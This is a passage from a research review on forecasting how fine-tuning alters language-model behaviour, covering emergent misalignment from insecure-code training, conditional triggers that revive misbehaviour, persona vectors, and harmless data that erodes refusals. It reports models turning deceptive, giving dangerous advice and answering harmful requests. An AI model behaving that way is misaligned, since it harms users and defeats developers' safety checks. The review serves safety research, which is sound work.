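Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is

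(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 60% to 70%, for example, gives 0.25, because 10 points is a quarter of the 40 left before 100%. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, 0.24 for Qwen3-8B and 0.20 for Qwen3-32B. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its shift may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

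These rankings come from a single seed per fine-tune, a serious limitation given how often the seed changed Schreiber and Goldstein's results. Domingues and colleagues also checked that the ranking of models stayed stable when they left out any one dataset. This shows that no single dataset dominates the average, but it doesn't test whether a model's results on 12 datasets predict its result on the thirteenth.

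Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 in these eight models on the original eight questions. Predicting no change would have been correct for them, although it was wrong for GPT-4o. A forecast based on GPT-4o's 20% rate would have been far too high.

### How much training does it take?

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout the roughly 40 steps of training to find out when emergent misalignment appears. For each run that ended in misalignment, they identified the last copy whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of its secure-code counterpart. On average, these copies had learnt 93% of the insecure-coding task. The figure was at least 90% in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. Misalignment therefore tended to appear late, and stopping training early could avoid it while sacrificing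 only a little of the coding task.

Early stopping relies on measuring the model during training, so it isn't a forecast. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each stopping point after testing copies of the model from the same run. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24, based on the first, would have ended up with a misaligned model.

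The stopping point also depends on what the developer measures and on the training data. In one run, the last copy of Llama-3.1-70B whose results on a truthfulness test were unaffected had learnt none of the coding task. When the training data was medical advice, misalignment appeared after models had learnt about 39% of the task on average, and early stopping never preserved 90% of it.

OpenAI doesn't give customers copies of GPT-4o saved partway through fine-tuning, so for that model Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance and lost 76.5% of the misalignment.

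Training beyond one pass through the data may add little. In the only such experiment Evans described on AXRP, repeating the 6,000 examples barely changed the rate. He explains that once the model almost always writes insecure code, it has little more to learn from the examples. The effect could still start late, rising near the end of the first pass and then levelling off.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment also increased as the model fitted its training data more closely. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training. Runs that fitted the data more closely gave more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.75 between training error and harmlessness on 320 test questions. No learning-rate schedule clearly avoided the harm. Among runs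 with equal or better fit, the largest advantage in harmlessness was about 2 points out of 100. On a set of only 24 questions, this advantage appeared to be 17 points, probably by chance.

This relation between fit and harm could help a developer predict how strong the effect will be in another run on the same data. But a new dataset could have a different relation, which the developer wouldn't know before training.

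### The persona explanation

In Evans's explanation, a model first learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, and later training teaches it to answer as one character, the helpful assistant. That character would rarely put a security hole in a novice's code, so fine-tuning on insecure code has to make such answers more likely. It could do this by teaching a narrow exception for code or by making the assistant more malicious in general. The general change may be easier to learn, because the original training text contains many broadly malicious characters but few who are malicious only when writing code.

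This would explain why requesting the insecure code for a security class makes such a difference, since supplying it on request is not malicious. It would also explain why the effect is incomplete. Once the assistant reliably writes insecure code, further training does little to make it malicious on other subjects, so its ordinary persona can survive there.

Nadaf tested whether such a persona exists in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so any difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf found the main directions of this difference in each of four unrelated subjects. The average overlap between subjects was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

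Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations every time it processed text during a harmful fine-tune. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Evans's team and others have used similar directions, called persona vectors, to strengthen or weaken particular traits.

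Together, these results are good evidence that the model already had the means to behave as a broadly reckless character, but weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning works by activating that character. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the removal may have blocked learning more generally. All the measurements come from one model.

A rival explanation is that harmful fine-tuning mainly erodes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. But initial alignment didn't predict how much more alignment models lost from insecure code than from secure code. Erosion may therefore explain the effects of fine-tuning in general better than the extra harm from insecure code.

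The persona explanation has helped researchers think of new experiments. To see whether harmless facts could also evoke a harmful character, Evans's team fine-tuned a model on about 90 such facts that fit Hitler, such as a taste for Wagner. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views, which the training data had not mentioned. However, Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team had adjusted the set-up to make it work, so this was not a clean test of a prediction made in advance.

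The explanation is also very flexible. Evans suggested that a persona trying to be unhelpful might account for the misalignment that follows training on wrong maths answers, and perhaps for the weaker effect of training on recommendations of terrible films. But the explanation doesn't predict how often misalignment will occur, or reliably predict which models will change. When his team trained models to use outdated bird names, some began to write as if they were living in the 19th century while others did not, and the team was still trying to find out why.

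### Where the harmful behaviour appears

A model can look safe on ordinary questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Its misalignment rate on the standard questions fell almost to zero. With a coding-related system prompt, the model again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Evans reported a similar problem with inoculation prompting, in which training prompts present the bad behaviour as acceptable.

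The trigger can be something a developer is unlikely to test. In another experiment, Evans's team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal, except that those containing fish or seafood included a poisonous ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

Two fine-tunes with the same overall rate may have made different behaviours worse. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. Deception was the largest difference in most of these cases. The overall rate was still a useful guide to average harm, with a correlation of 0.84, but a developer worried about deception would need to measure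 it directly.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after a harmful fine-tune. They recorded the original model's activations while it read each question. For an activation vector *a* and each of 150 random directions *d*, they computed (*a* · *d*)², which measures how strongly the activations point along that direction. They then fitted a linear formula that uses these 150 numbers to predict a question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning.

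The formula explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the fine-tune and the version of the method. In the best case, its typical error was 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 points when predicting the average score for every question. Shuffling the scores removed this accuracy, so the activations contained information about where the harm would appear.

In this test the researchers held out questions, but not fine-tunes. They fitted a separate formula for each of three combinations of model, training data and test set, using the fine-tuned model's scores on the remaining questions. A developer could use the method to reduce testing after fine-tuning a model, but could not yet use it to decide whether to fine-tune the model. Two of the fine-tunes, one on financial advice and one on insecure code, started from the same model and were tested on the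 same 320 questions. Fitting the formula to one and using it to predict the other's scores would be a harder and more useful test.

Nadaf came closer to a forecast made before training. Nadaf used the original model and the training data to calculate how far the first training step would shift the model's preference towards misaligned answers over aligned ones, for each of 75 groups of prompts. The calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts over as many as 375 steps. Most of this success came from identifying prompts on which almost any fine-tuning would change the model's preferences. The first step also favoured misaligned answers slightly more when the training data was insecure code than when it was the same code with an educational purpose. But when the trained models answered freely, those trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers more often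 (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

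## Can one tell which harmless fine-tunes will weaken a model's refusals?

Emergent misalignment usually comes from training data with something wrong in it, such as insecure code. Refusals are more fragile, and fine-tuning on harmless data such as school maths can lead a model to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. Researchers have found several ways to estimate which harmless data carries the most risk. These methods often rank datasets or examples roughly correctly, but developers can't yet use them to be sure that a particular fine-tune will leave refusals intact.

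### How much harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on common datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. Fine-tuning made the answers more harmful, though less than training on harmful examples did. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training purely for helpfulness might make them less cautious, but a developer can't use either explanation to work out which datasets to avoid.

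Later measurements differ widely between tasks. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests if the new data was school maths, 46.4% if it was Python code and 6.2% if it was film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The maths and review sets both had 5,000 examples and the code set had 10,000, so the amount of data doesn't explain the order.

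Which dataset does the most damage also depends on the model, so a ranking made on one model can mislead a developer choosing data for another. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned all the weights of two small models on three harmless datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. Training on 100 maths problems did the least damage to Llama-3.2-3B, raising its score from 1.11 to 1.38, but the most to Qwen3-1.7B, whose score rose from 1.24 to 3.42.

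Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found large effects after training on only 100 Alpaca examples. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as well as copies of each that they had given extra safety training before this training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered harmfully, averaged over two random seeds.

| Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, adapters | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, adapters |
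|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, original | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

Both Llama versions with extra safety training started at 0%, but one ended at 85.7% and the other at 59.6%, so their refusal rates before fine-tuning did not predict the difference. The training method mattered even more. Fine-tuning the original models with adapters on 100 Alpaca examples made them slightly safer. The adapter runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the restriction on the weights may not fully explain this.

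Some of the damage may come from harsh training. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples, and a developer might reject such a model anyway. But Qwen lost less than 5 points and still gave harmful answers to 63.6% of the requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found almost no change after an ordinary Alpaca fine-tune, and the rate at which the original model refuses the training inputs, a simple candidate predictor, barely predicted how the results of nine other fine-tunes ranked (a correlation of 0.10).

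### The overlap between two gradients

The simplest predictor compares what the new task does to the weights with what safety needs. Let the safety loss be a number that is low when the model gives high probability to refusing dangerous requests. Its gradient, *g*ₛ, lists how steeply this loss rises as each weight increases. The task loss has its own gradient, *g*ₜ, and one training step with learning rate *η* changes the weights by −*η g*ₜ. If the step is small, the safety loss changes by its slope times the movement:

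change in safety loss ≈ −*η* (*g*ₛ · *g*ₜ)

The product in brackets is the overlap, found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The table applies the formula to three invented tasks, using a model with only two weights, a safety gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Task | Task gradient | Overlap | Predicted change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
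| Summaries | (1, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | −0.4 |
| Maths | (−3, 1) | −6 + 1 = −5 | +0.5 |
| Code | (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The formula predicts that training on summaries would make this model safer and that training on maths would make it less safe. It predicts no change from training on code, because the code gradient is at right angles to the safety gradient. A developer can do the calculation before training, since it needs only the original model and some examples of each kind. But it covers only a single training step, and both gradients change as the weights move.

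A method called A-GEM turns the formula into a safeguard. Whenever the overlap is negative, it replaces the task gradient with

*g*ₜ − ((*g*ₜ · *g*ₛ) / |*g*ₛ|²) *g*ₛ

For the maths task this gives (−3, 1) + (2, 1) = (−1, 2), which has no overlap with the safety gradient. Alssum and colleagues applied A-GEM throughout training, using a stored set of safety examples one-twentieth the size of the task data. The harmful-response rate was 0.9% after fine-tuning on maths, 0.4% after code and 1.6% after film reviews. The model solved 22.6% of the maths test problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

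This is good evidence that conflict between the gradients during training causes much of the damage. It doesn't show that a developer can predict the damage from the gradients at the start, because A-GEM keeps checking for conflict as the model changes.

### When the path bends towards harm

A more accurate formula adds the curvature of the safety loss, which describes how its slope changes as the weights move:

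change in safety loss ≈ −*η* (*g*ₛ · *g*ₜ) + ½ *η*² (*g*ₜᵀ *H g*ₜ)

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss. The second term matters most in a model with thorough safety training. If that training has brought the safety loss to its minimum, *g*ₛ is zero, so the first term is zero for every fine-tune. The damage then depends on whether the weights move in directions where the safety loss curves steeply upwards.

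There are probably few such directions. A random movement in a model with *n* weights has on average only *d*/*n* of its squared length in any *d* chosen directions. With ten sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in a hundred million, so an unrelated task should be almost harmless. Springer and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails because training doesn't follow a straight line. If *g* is the task gradient at the start and *G* is the table of second derivatives of the task loss, the movement after a short training time *t* is

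−*t g* + ½ *t*² *G g*

The second part may lie partly along a sensitive direction even when the first part is at right angles to all of them. Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, both starting at 0. The safety loss is 4*x*², so only *x* matters for safety, and the task loss is −*y* − *xy*. The task gradient at the start is (0, −1), so a developer who calculated the overlap then would find exactly zero, and training begins by increasing *y* alone. But the slope of the task loss in the *x* direction is −*y*, so once *y* has grown, training increases *x* too. After a short time *t*, *y* is about *t* and *x* is about *t*²/2, which makes the safety loss about *t*⁴. Training for twice as long therefore multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

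Springer and colleagues present a theorem that extends this *t*⁴ growth to large models. It needs the following assumptions:

- The original model is already at its best on the safety examples. A weaker condition will do, in which the safety loss rises at least as fast as its curvature implies, apart from a small error.
- A few directions contain nearly all the curvature of the safety loss.
- The task gradient is almost at right angles to those directions at the start.
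- The curvature of the task loss pushes the path towards them with at least a certain strength, *γ*.
- Both losses are smooth, and training follows the gradient in very small steps and stays close to the starting weights.

The proof has a gap even under these assumptions. Its lower bound on the damage is *γ*²*t*⁴/8 minus an error of order *t*³, and for small *t* the error exceeds the main term. If *γ* is 1 and the error is exactly *t*³, the bound is negative until *t* reaches 8, although the theorem is about the start of training. The two-weight example avoids this because its safety loss is exactly quadratic and its path starts at an exact right angle.

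Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but that conclusion follows only if the fourth assumption holds. They confirmed that a few directions dominate the curvature in real models, but did not measure *γ* because it would take too much computation. In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.11 before adapter training and 1.10 after training on either maths or summaries of conversations.

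They also tested a simpler overlap score, which multiplies the change in the weights by the curvature of the safety loss. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the score was clearly higher for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary harmless data. However, computing it requires the weight changes from the finished fine-tune, so it can't help a developer decide whether to train. It might save some safety testing afterwards.

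The overlap score also did not clearly separate the most relevant dataset, 100 harmless Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked out as risky, from the ordinary ones. Full fine-tuning on these examples raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random Alpaca examples. With adapters, the overlap score had no clear relation to harm for any of the data.

### Less conflict, less damage, but still a collapse

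If gradient conflict at the start were the main cause, a developer could protect refusals by training only on examples with little conflict. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the direction of the gradient from a set of harmful examples, then fine-tuned all the weights on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. They repeated this with a second ranking method. The rankings used no results from these fine-tunes, so the test was out of sample.

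| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Random 100 | Lowest 100, first ranking | Lowest 100, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The first ranking reduced the harmful-response rate for every version, at best from 83.0% to 54.2%. The second raised it for one version. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method as a measure of gradient size and answer length. It does not use the gradient's direction, so its results are weak evidence about gradient conflict. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence, because the rates for random examples differ by up to 4 points from those Guo and colleagues report elsewhere for 100 Alpaca examples.

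Gradient conflict therefore helps predict how much a fine-tune will weaken refusals, but it failed to predict whether a fine-tune would weaken them at all, because every fine-tune in the table left the harmful-response rate above 52%. A developer with a release limit of 10% would have had to reject all of them, including those ranked least risky. With adapters trained on 100 Alpaca examples, the original model's harmful-response rate stayed at 2.4%, so the training method had a larger effect than the choice of examples.

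Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict is not necessary for the collapse, but their test supports only the narrower conclusion that low conflict in the original model is not enough to prevent it. The ranking is relative, so the 100 examples with the least conflict may still have conflicted somewhat with safety. Conflict could also have developed during training. A-GEM, which checks for conflict during training, kept harmful responses below 2% in experiments by Alssum and colleagues, although those experiments used adapters and a different model.

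Guo and colleagues prefer the explanation that the fine-tuned model still recognises dangerous requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. The ease of repair supports this explanation, since ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0% after a 100-example fine-tune. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost no computation remains after the final layer, so copying its activations nearly copies the answer. The explanation also gives no way to predict which fine-tunes will weaken refusals.

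### Risk scores for single examples

Wang and colleagues developed a score that does use direction. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on preference data that favours safe answers. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a danger direction *d* and a safety direction *s*. For a training example *z*, they calculate the update *u* that one training step on it would make, and then

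score(*z*) = Σ (*u* · *d* − *u* · *s*)

The sum runs over the tables of weights that have adapters, and *u*, *d* and *s* are each scaled to length 1 within each table. Without this scaling, short answers get high scores whether or not they do much harm.

The same approximation as before gives the score a meaning. If the weights differ little, the overlap between an example's unscaled update and the full danger direction is roughly proportional to

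loss of the original model on *z* − loss of the harmful model on *z*

A high overlap means that the harmful model assigns a higher probability to the example's answer than the original model does. Even an example with innocent text gets a high score if it resembles the harmful model's writing more than the safety-trained model's. The approximation is loose here because *d* and *s* come from complete training runs.

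To test the score, Wang and colleagues used it to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, took five sets of 1,000 from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. With Llama-3.1-8B and Dolly, the harmful-response rates were 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%, in that order. The rates fell from each set to the next in 10 of 12 settings. Five rates have only a 1 in 120 chance of falling in perfect order by luck, so the score clearly contains information about risk. But the 12 settings cover only six combinations of model and dataset, each scored with two danger directions.

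A much simpler baseline, an existing model that rates the safety of a text, was almost as good at separating the riskiest set from the safest. The average gap between the two was 43.8 percentage points, compared with 49.9 for the new score. But the baseline ranked the sets in between poorly, and put all five in the right order in only one of six settings.

The test was not properly held out, because the outcomes influenced the choice of predictor. The score depends on the weights at which one calculates the updates, and Wang and colleagues looked for weights where safety was especially sensitive to further change. They found these with pilot fine-tunes on harmless data, in some cases the same dataset they later scored. When their first choice of starting point did not predict the damage consistently, they sometimes switched to a lower-ranked one, and they mark three of their 12 settings as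 switched. With a less sensitive starting point, the rate for the Dolly set predicted to be riskiest fell from 71.3% to 38.4% on Qwen3-8B, and the five sets were no longer in order.

Tests on other models come closer to a forecast. Scores from Llama ranked the sets correctly for Qwen, and vice versa. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked them correctly for the versions with 14 and 32 billion weights, apart from one tie. But the rate for the riskiest set ranged from 10.7% to 79.6% across these tests, so a developer can use the score to choose which examples to drop but not to predict how harmful the resulting model will be. The tests also ranked examples within a dataset, while a developer choosing between two datasets needs scores that can be compared across them.

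Even an accurate measure of drift towards harm may not predict behaviour in a simple way. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights first moved quickly in the danger direction, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1, so a developer who extended the early trend in a straight line would not have predicted the later drop.

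### Why a small edit can change unrelated answers

*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, studies a more general version of the problem. It defines spillover as the change that fine-tuning on a few examples causes in a model's outputs on other inputs. A simple example is a model that multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. Training the model to raise its output for (1, 0) by 1 increases the first weight by 1. The output for (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6, while the output for (0, 1) stays the same. In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input numbers. Training on one input can therefore change the output for another that looks unrelated, if their gradients overlap.

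Their theorem gives a minimum for the average squared change on the other inputs:

spillover ≥ *c* (*γ r* / *σ*)²

Here *r* is the original model's total error on the new examples, *σ* is the greatest sensitivity of its outputs on those examples to the weights, and *c* is a constant. The overlap, *γ*, is the smallest change in the model's outputs on the other inputs when the weights move one unit in any direction spanned by the new examples' gradients. Correcting an error of size *r* requires moving the weights by roughly *r*/*σ* or more, and each unit of movement in these directions changes the other outputs by at least *γ*. Keeping the weights close to their starting point therefore can't remove the spillover if the model still has to fit the new examples.

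The proof assumes squared error, few examples, gradients that change smoothly, and weights that move only a little. Language models usually train on a different loss and often on thousands of examples. The bound weakens as examples are added, because *γ* depends on the direction with the least overlap.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and small neural networks with artificial data, averaging 40 trials for each condition. Spillover rose with overlap, and it stayed large at high overlap even when a penalty kept the weights close to their starting values. Spillover could also grow as the other inputs moved further from the training examples, and they took this as evidence against distance as an explanation. But they increased the distance by making the inputs larger, which in a linear model also makes any change in the output larger.

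The theory's success on newly generated models is evidence for it, because it was not fitted to these trials. It has not yet passed such a test on a real language model, which Awasthi and colleagues say is still needed. To apply the theory to refusals, a developer would use dangerous requests as the other inputs and calculate the overlap before training. This would give a minimum amount of change, but would not show whether the model would refuse more or less often.

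## Can the training data show in advance what a model will learn?

The gradient methods for predicting refusals need a known danger to measure against, such as a set of harmful answers. A developer may want to know what else a dataset will teach, including habits nobody has thought to test for. Several research teams have tried to find out by running the data through the model before training and reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

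A model computes activations for any text it reads, so a developer can see how it represents a dataset before training the model on it. If the responses in the dataset produce activations that the model normally produces when it flatters someone, training on those responses may make the model more flattering in general, even if a human reader finds nothing flattering in the responses.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a reason why training data might show in advance what a model will learn. Fine-tuning changes weights, but the effect can amount to adding the same vector to the activations whenever the model processes text. If that vector points in the direction of a trait, fine-tuning has the same effect as strengthening the trait by adding the vector manually. Only experiments can show how often real fine-tuning works this way.

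### A direction for each trait

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues represented a character trait as a direction in the model's activations. To find the direction for "evil", a researcher gives the model one instruction that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, then collects its answers to a set of questions under each. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the intended persona and for coherence, and the researcher discards any that fall short on either. At a chosen layer of the model, the persona vector is

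*v* = *h*₊ − *h*₋

where *h*₊ is the average activation over the words of the answers that show the trait, and *h*₋ is the average over the answers that show its opposite.

Such a vector is useful for prediction only if the direction exists before fine-tuning and keeps its meaning afterwards. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues checked this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), using copies of the open model Olmo 3 saved during its original training. They could extract working vectors from a copy that had completed only 0.22% of that training. Adding these early vectors to the finished assistant's activations still made its answers more evil or sycophantic.

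To predict what a training example will do, Chen and colleagues compared its response with the one the model would have written itself:

score = *v* · (*a*(training response) − *a*(model's own response))

Here *a* is the average activation over a response. Suppose activations had only two numbers, *v* were (0.6, 0.8), and the model's own response gave (2, 1). If the training response gives (3, 2), the difference is (1, 1) and the score is 1.4. If the training response instead gives (2, 1.1), the score is only 0.08. This second response points strongly in the direction of the trait, at 2.08, but the model's own response is already at 2.0, so the model has little to learn from it. Averaging the scores over a dataset gives a prediction for the whole fine-tune.

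According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues showed that the vectors predict the personality shifts produced by narrow fine-tuning. The score can rank datasets by how far they should push a trait, but it has no natural unit. To predict a rate, a developer must first fine-tune the same model on other datasets and fit a line from score to rate, and that line may not hold for a new kind of dataset.

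### What the shortcut leaves out

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain when the score should fail. They derive it from the influence function, an older tool that estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. If the behaviour is activation in the direction *v*, and we ignore the curvature of the loss, the size of the estimate is

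*v*ᵀ (*J*₁ *J*₂ᵀ) *g*

The vector *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The table *J*₁ lists how the activations on a test question respond to each weight, and *J*₂ does the same for the training example. Their product therefore measures how far an activation change that would reduce the loss on the training example carries over to the test question. The persona score replaces this product with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that every such change carries over in full. It also replaces *g* with the difference between the two activations.

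This assumption is least plausible when the training data and the test questions are about different things. Kowal and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four mixtures of good and bad examples, drawn from opinions, medical advice, computer code and school maths. They ranked the examples by how much each should contribute to an evil persona, removed the highest-ranked ones, and retrained the model. The persona score worked well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. On maths solutions with mistakes, it was less reliable than the influence function. An even simpler version, which leaves out the model's own response, sometimes failed completely.

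The full calculation took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the persona score and 57 for the simpler version. The faster methods can therefore be worth using when the subjects match. On a real dataset of conversations, training on all the data raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the simplest method ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model learned to follow instructions as well as it did when trained on all the data.

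These experiments mostly test rankings within a dataset, like the risk scores for refusals. They also suggest that the effects of individual examples don't simply add up. A model trained on the mixture with insecure code had an evil score of about 1, but one trained only on the top-ranked examples scored roughly ten times as high.

### Imitating a fine-tune without training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict actual rates. They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method runs every training example through the original model, takes the activations at the last word, and averages them over the dataset. It then adds this average *h* to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

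new activation = *a* + *α h*

The scaling factor *α* controls how strongly the data affects the model. The predicted behaviour rate is the share of answers that show the behaviour under this treatment. Unlike a persona vector, the average uses no contrasting instructions, so it contains everything the examples have in common, including their format and subject.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. For one dataset, a model told to love pandas continued lists of numbers. Other datasets came from models told to love Ronald Reagan, New York City or the United Kingdom. People and language models then removed anything that seemed related to the preference. A keyword search found nothing in these datasets, and GPT-4o also found nothing, even when told what subliminal learning was.

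They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset and asked each resulting model for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned the preferred item, and the multiplicative errors of the method and the no-change baseline.

| Preference | Before | Predicted | After fine-tuning | Error of the method | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
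| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 24 | 22 |

The method correctly predicted three increases that nobody could have detected by reading the text, and the first two predictions were close. But it predicted increases of 7 to 13 percentage points in all four cases, while the actual changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. Its predictions were nearly the same for a dataset with a mild effect and one that made the model name Reagan almost every time. Its root-mean-square error over the four cases was 55 points, compared with 58 for predicting no change.

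For New York, the method predicted the wrong direction of change. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference also cut the rate at which the model mentioned the city, from 75.8% to 0.8%. Compared with that control, the model trained on the New York data showed a slightly stronger preference for the city. The method may therefore have correctly detected the preference in the data but missed a much larger effect of fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues counted any mention of the city, including in the reasoning the model writes before its answer, so fine-tuning could have lowered the rate just by shortening that reasoning, though they did not test this explanation.

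An experiment in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that preferences can move without any signal in the data. Preferences for animals fluctuated during fine-tuning on neutral data, and those that started higher fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. New York's starting rate of 76% was by far the highest of the four, but the steeper of the two fitted lines would add only about 6 points of fluctuation at that rate, so this relation doesn't explain New York's fall of 72 points.

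The choice of *α* makes the successes less convincing. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" meant closest to the fine-tuned model, they used the outcomes to choose the predictions. An appendix describes the choice differently, as the largest value that kept the text coherent while bringing out the preference most strongly. That rule doesn't require knowing the outcomes, but it almost rules out predicting a decrease, because an *α* of 0 reproduces the original model and the strongest result can't be weaker than that, except by chance. The predictions also vary a lot with *α*. With four examples from the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 15.6% at an *α* of 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the model began to produce nonsense.

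Wang and colleagues also set a prediction to zero if it differed too little from the original rate. For the ordinary data on New York, the method predicted almost no change from the original 75.8%, so they list its prediction as 0.0%. The actual rate was 0.8%, so the listed prediction looks accurate even though the unadjusted one was far too high.

On safety, the method was no more accurate than a baseline that predicted no change. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts. Four separate fine-tunes, two on harmless instructions and two on code, raised this rate to between 41.85% and 47.85%. The method correctly predicted an increase each time, but its root-mean-square error was 4.7 points, the same as the baseline's. It overestimated the effect of the harmless instructions and underestimated that of secure code, which raised the rate the most.

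The method takes about 450 seconds for the panda data, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tune, but someone must first think to ask about pandas.

### Ranking hundreds of values at once

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tried to predict many changes at once. They studied Olmo-3-7B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They measured its values with 43,960 questions, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. Another model judged how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, and a statistical model used these judgements to rank all the values. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during preference training.

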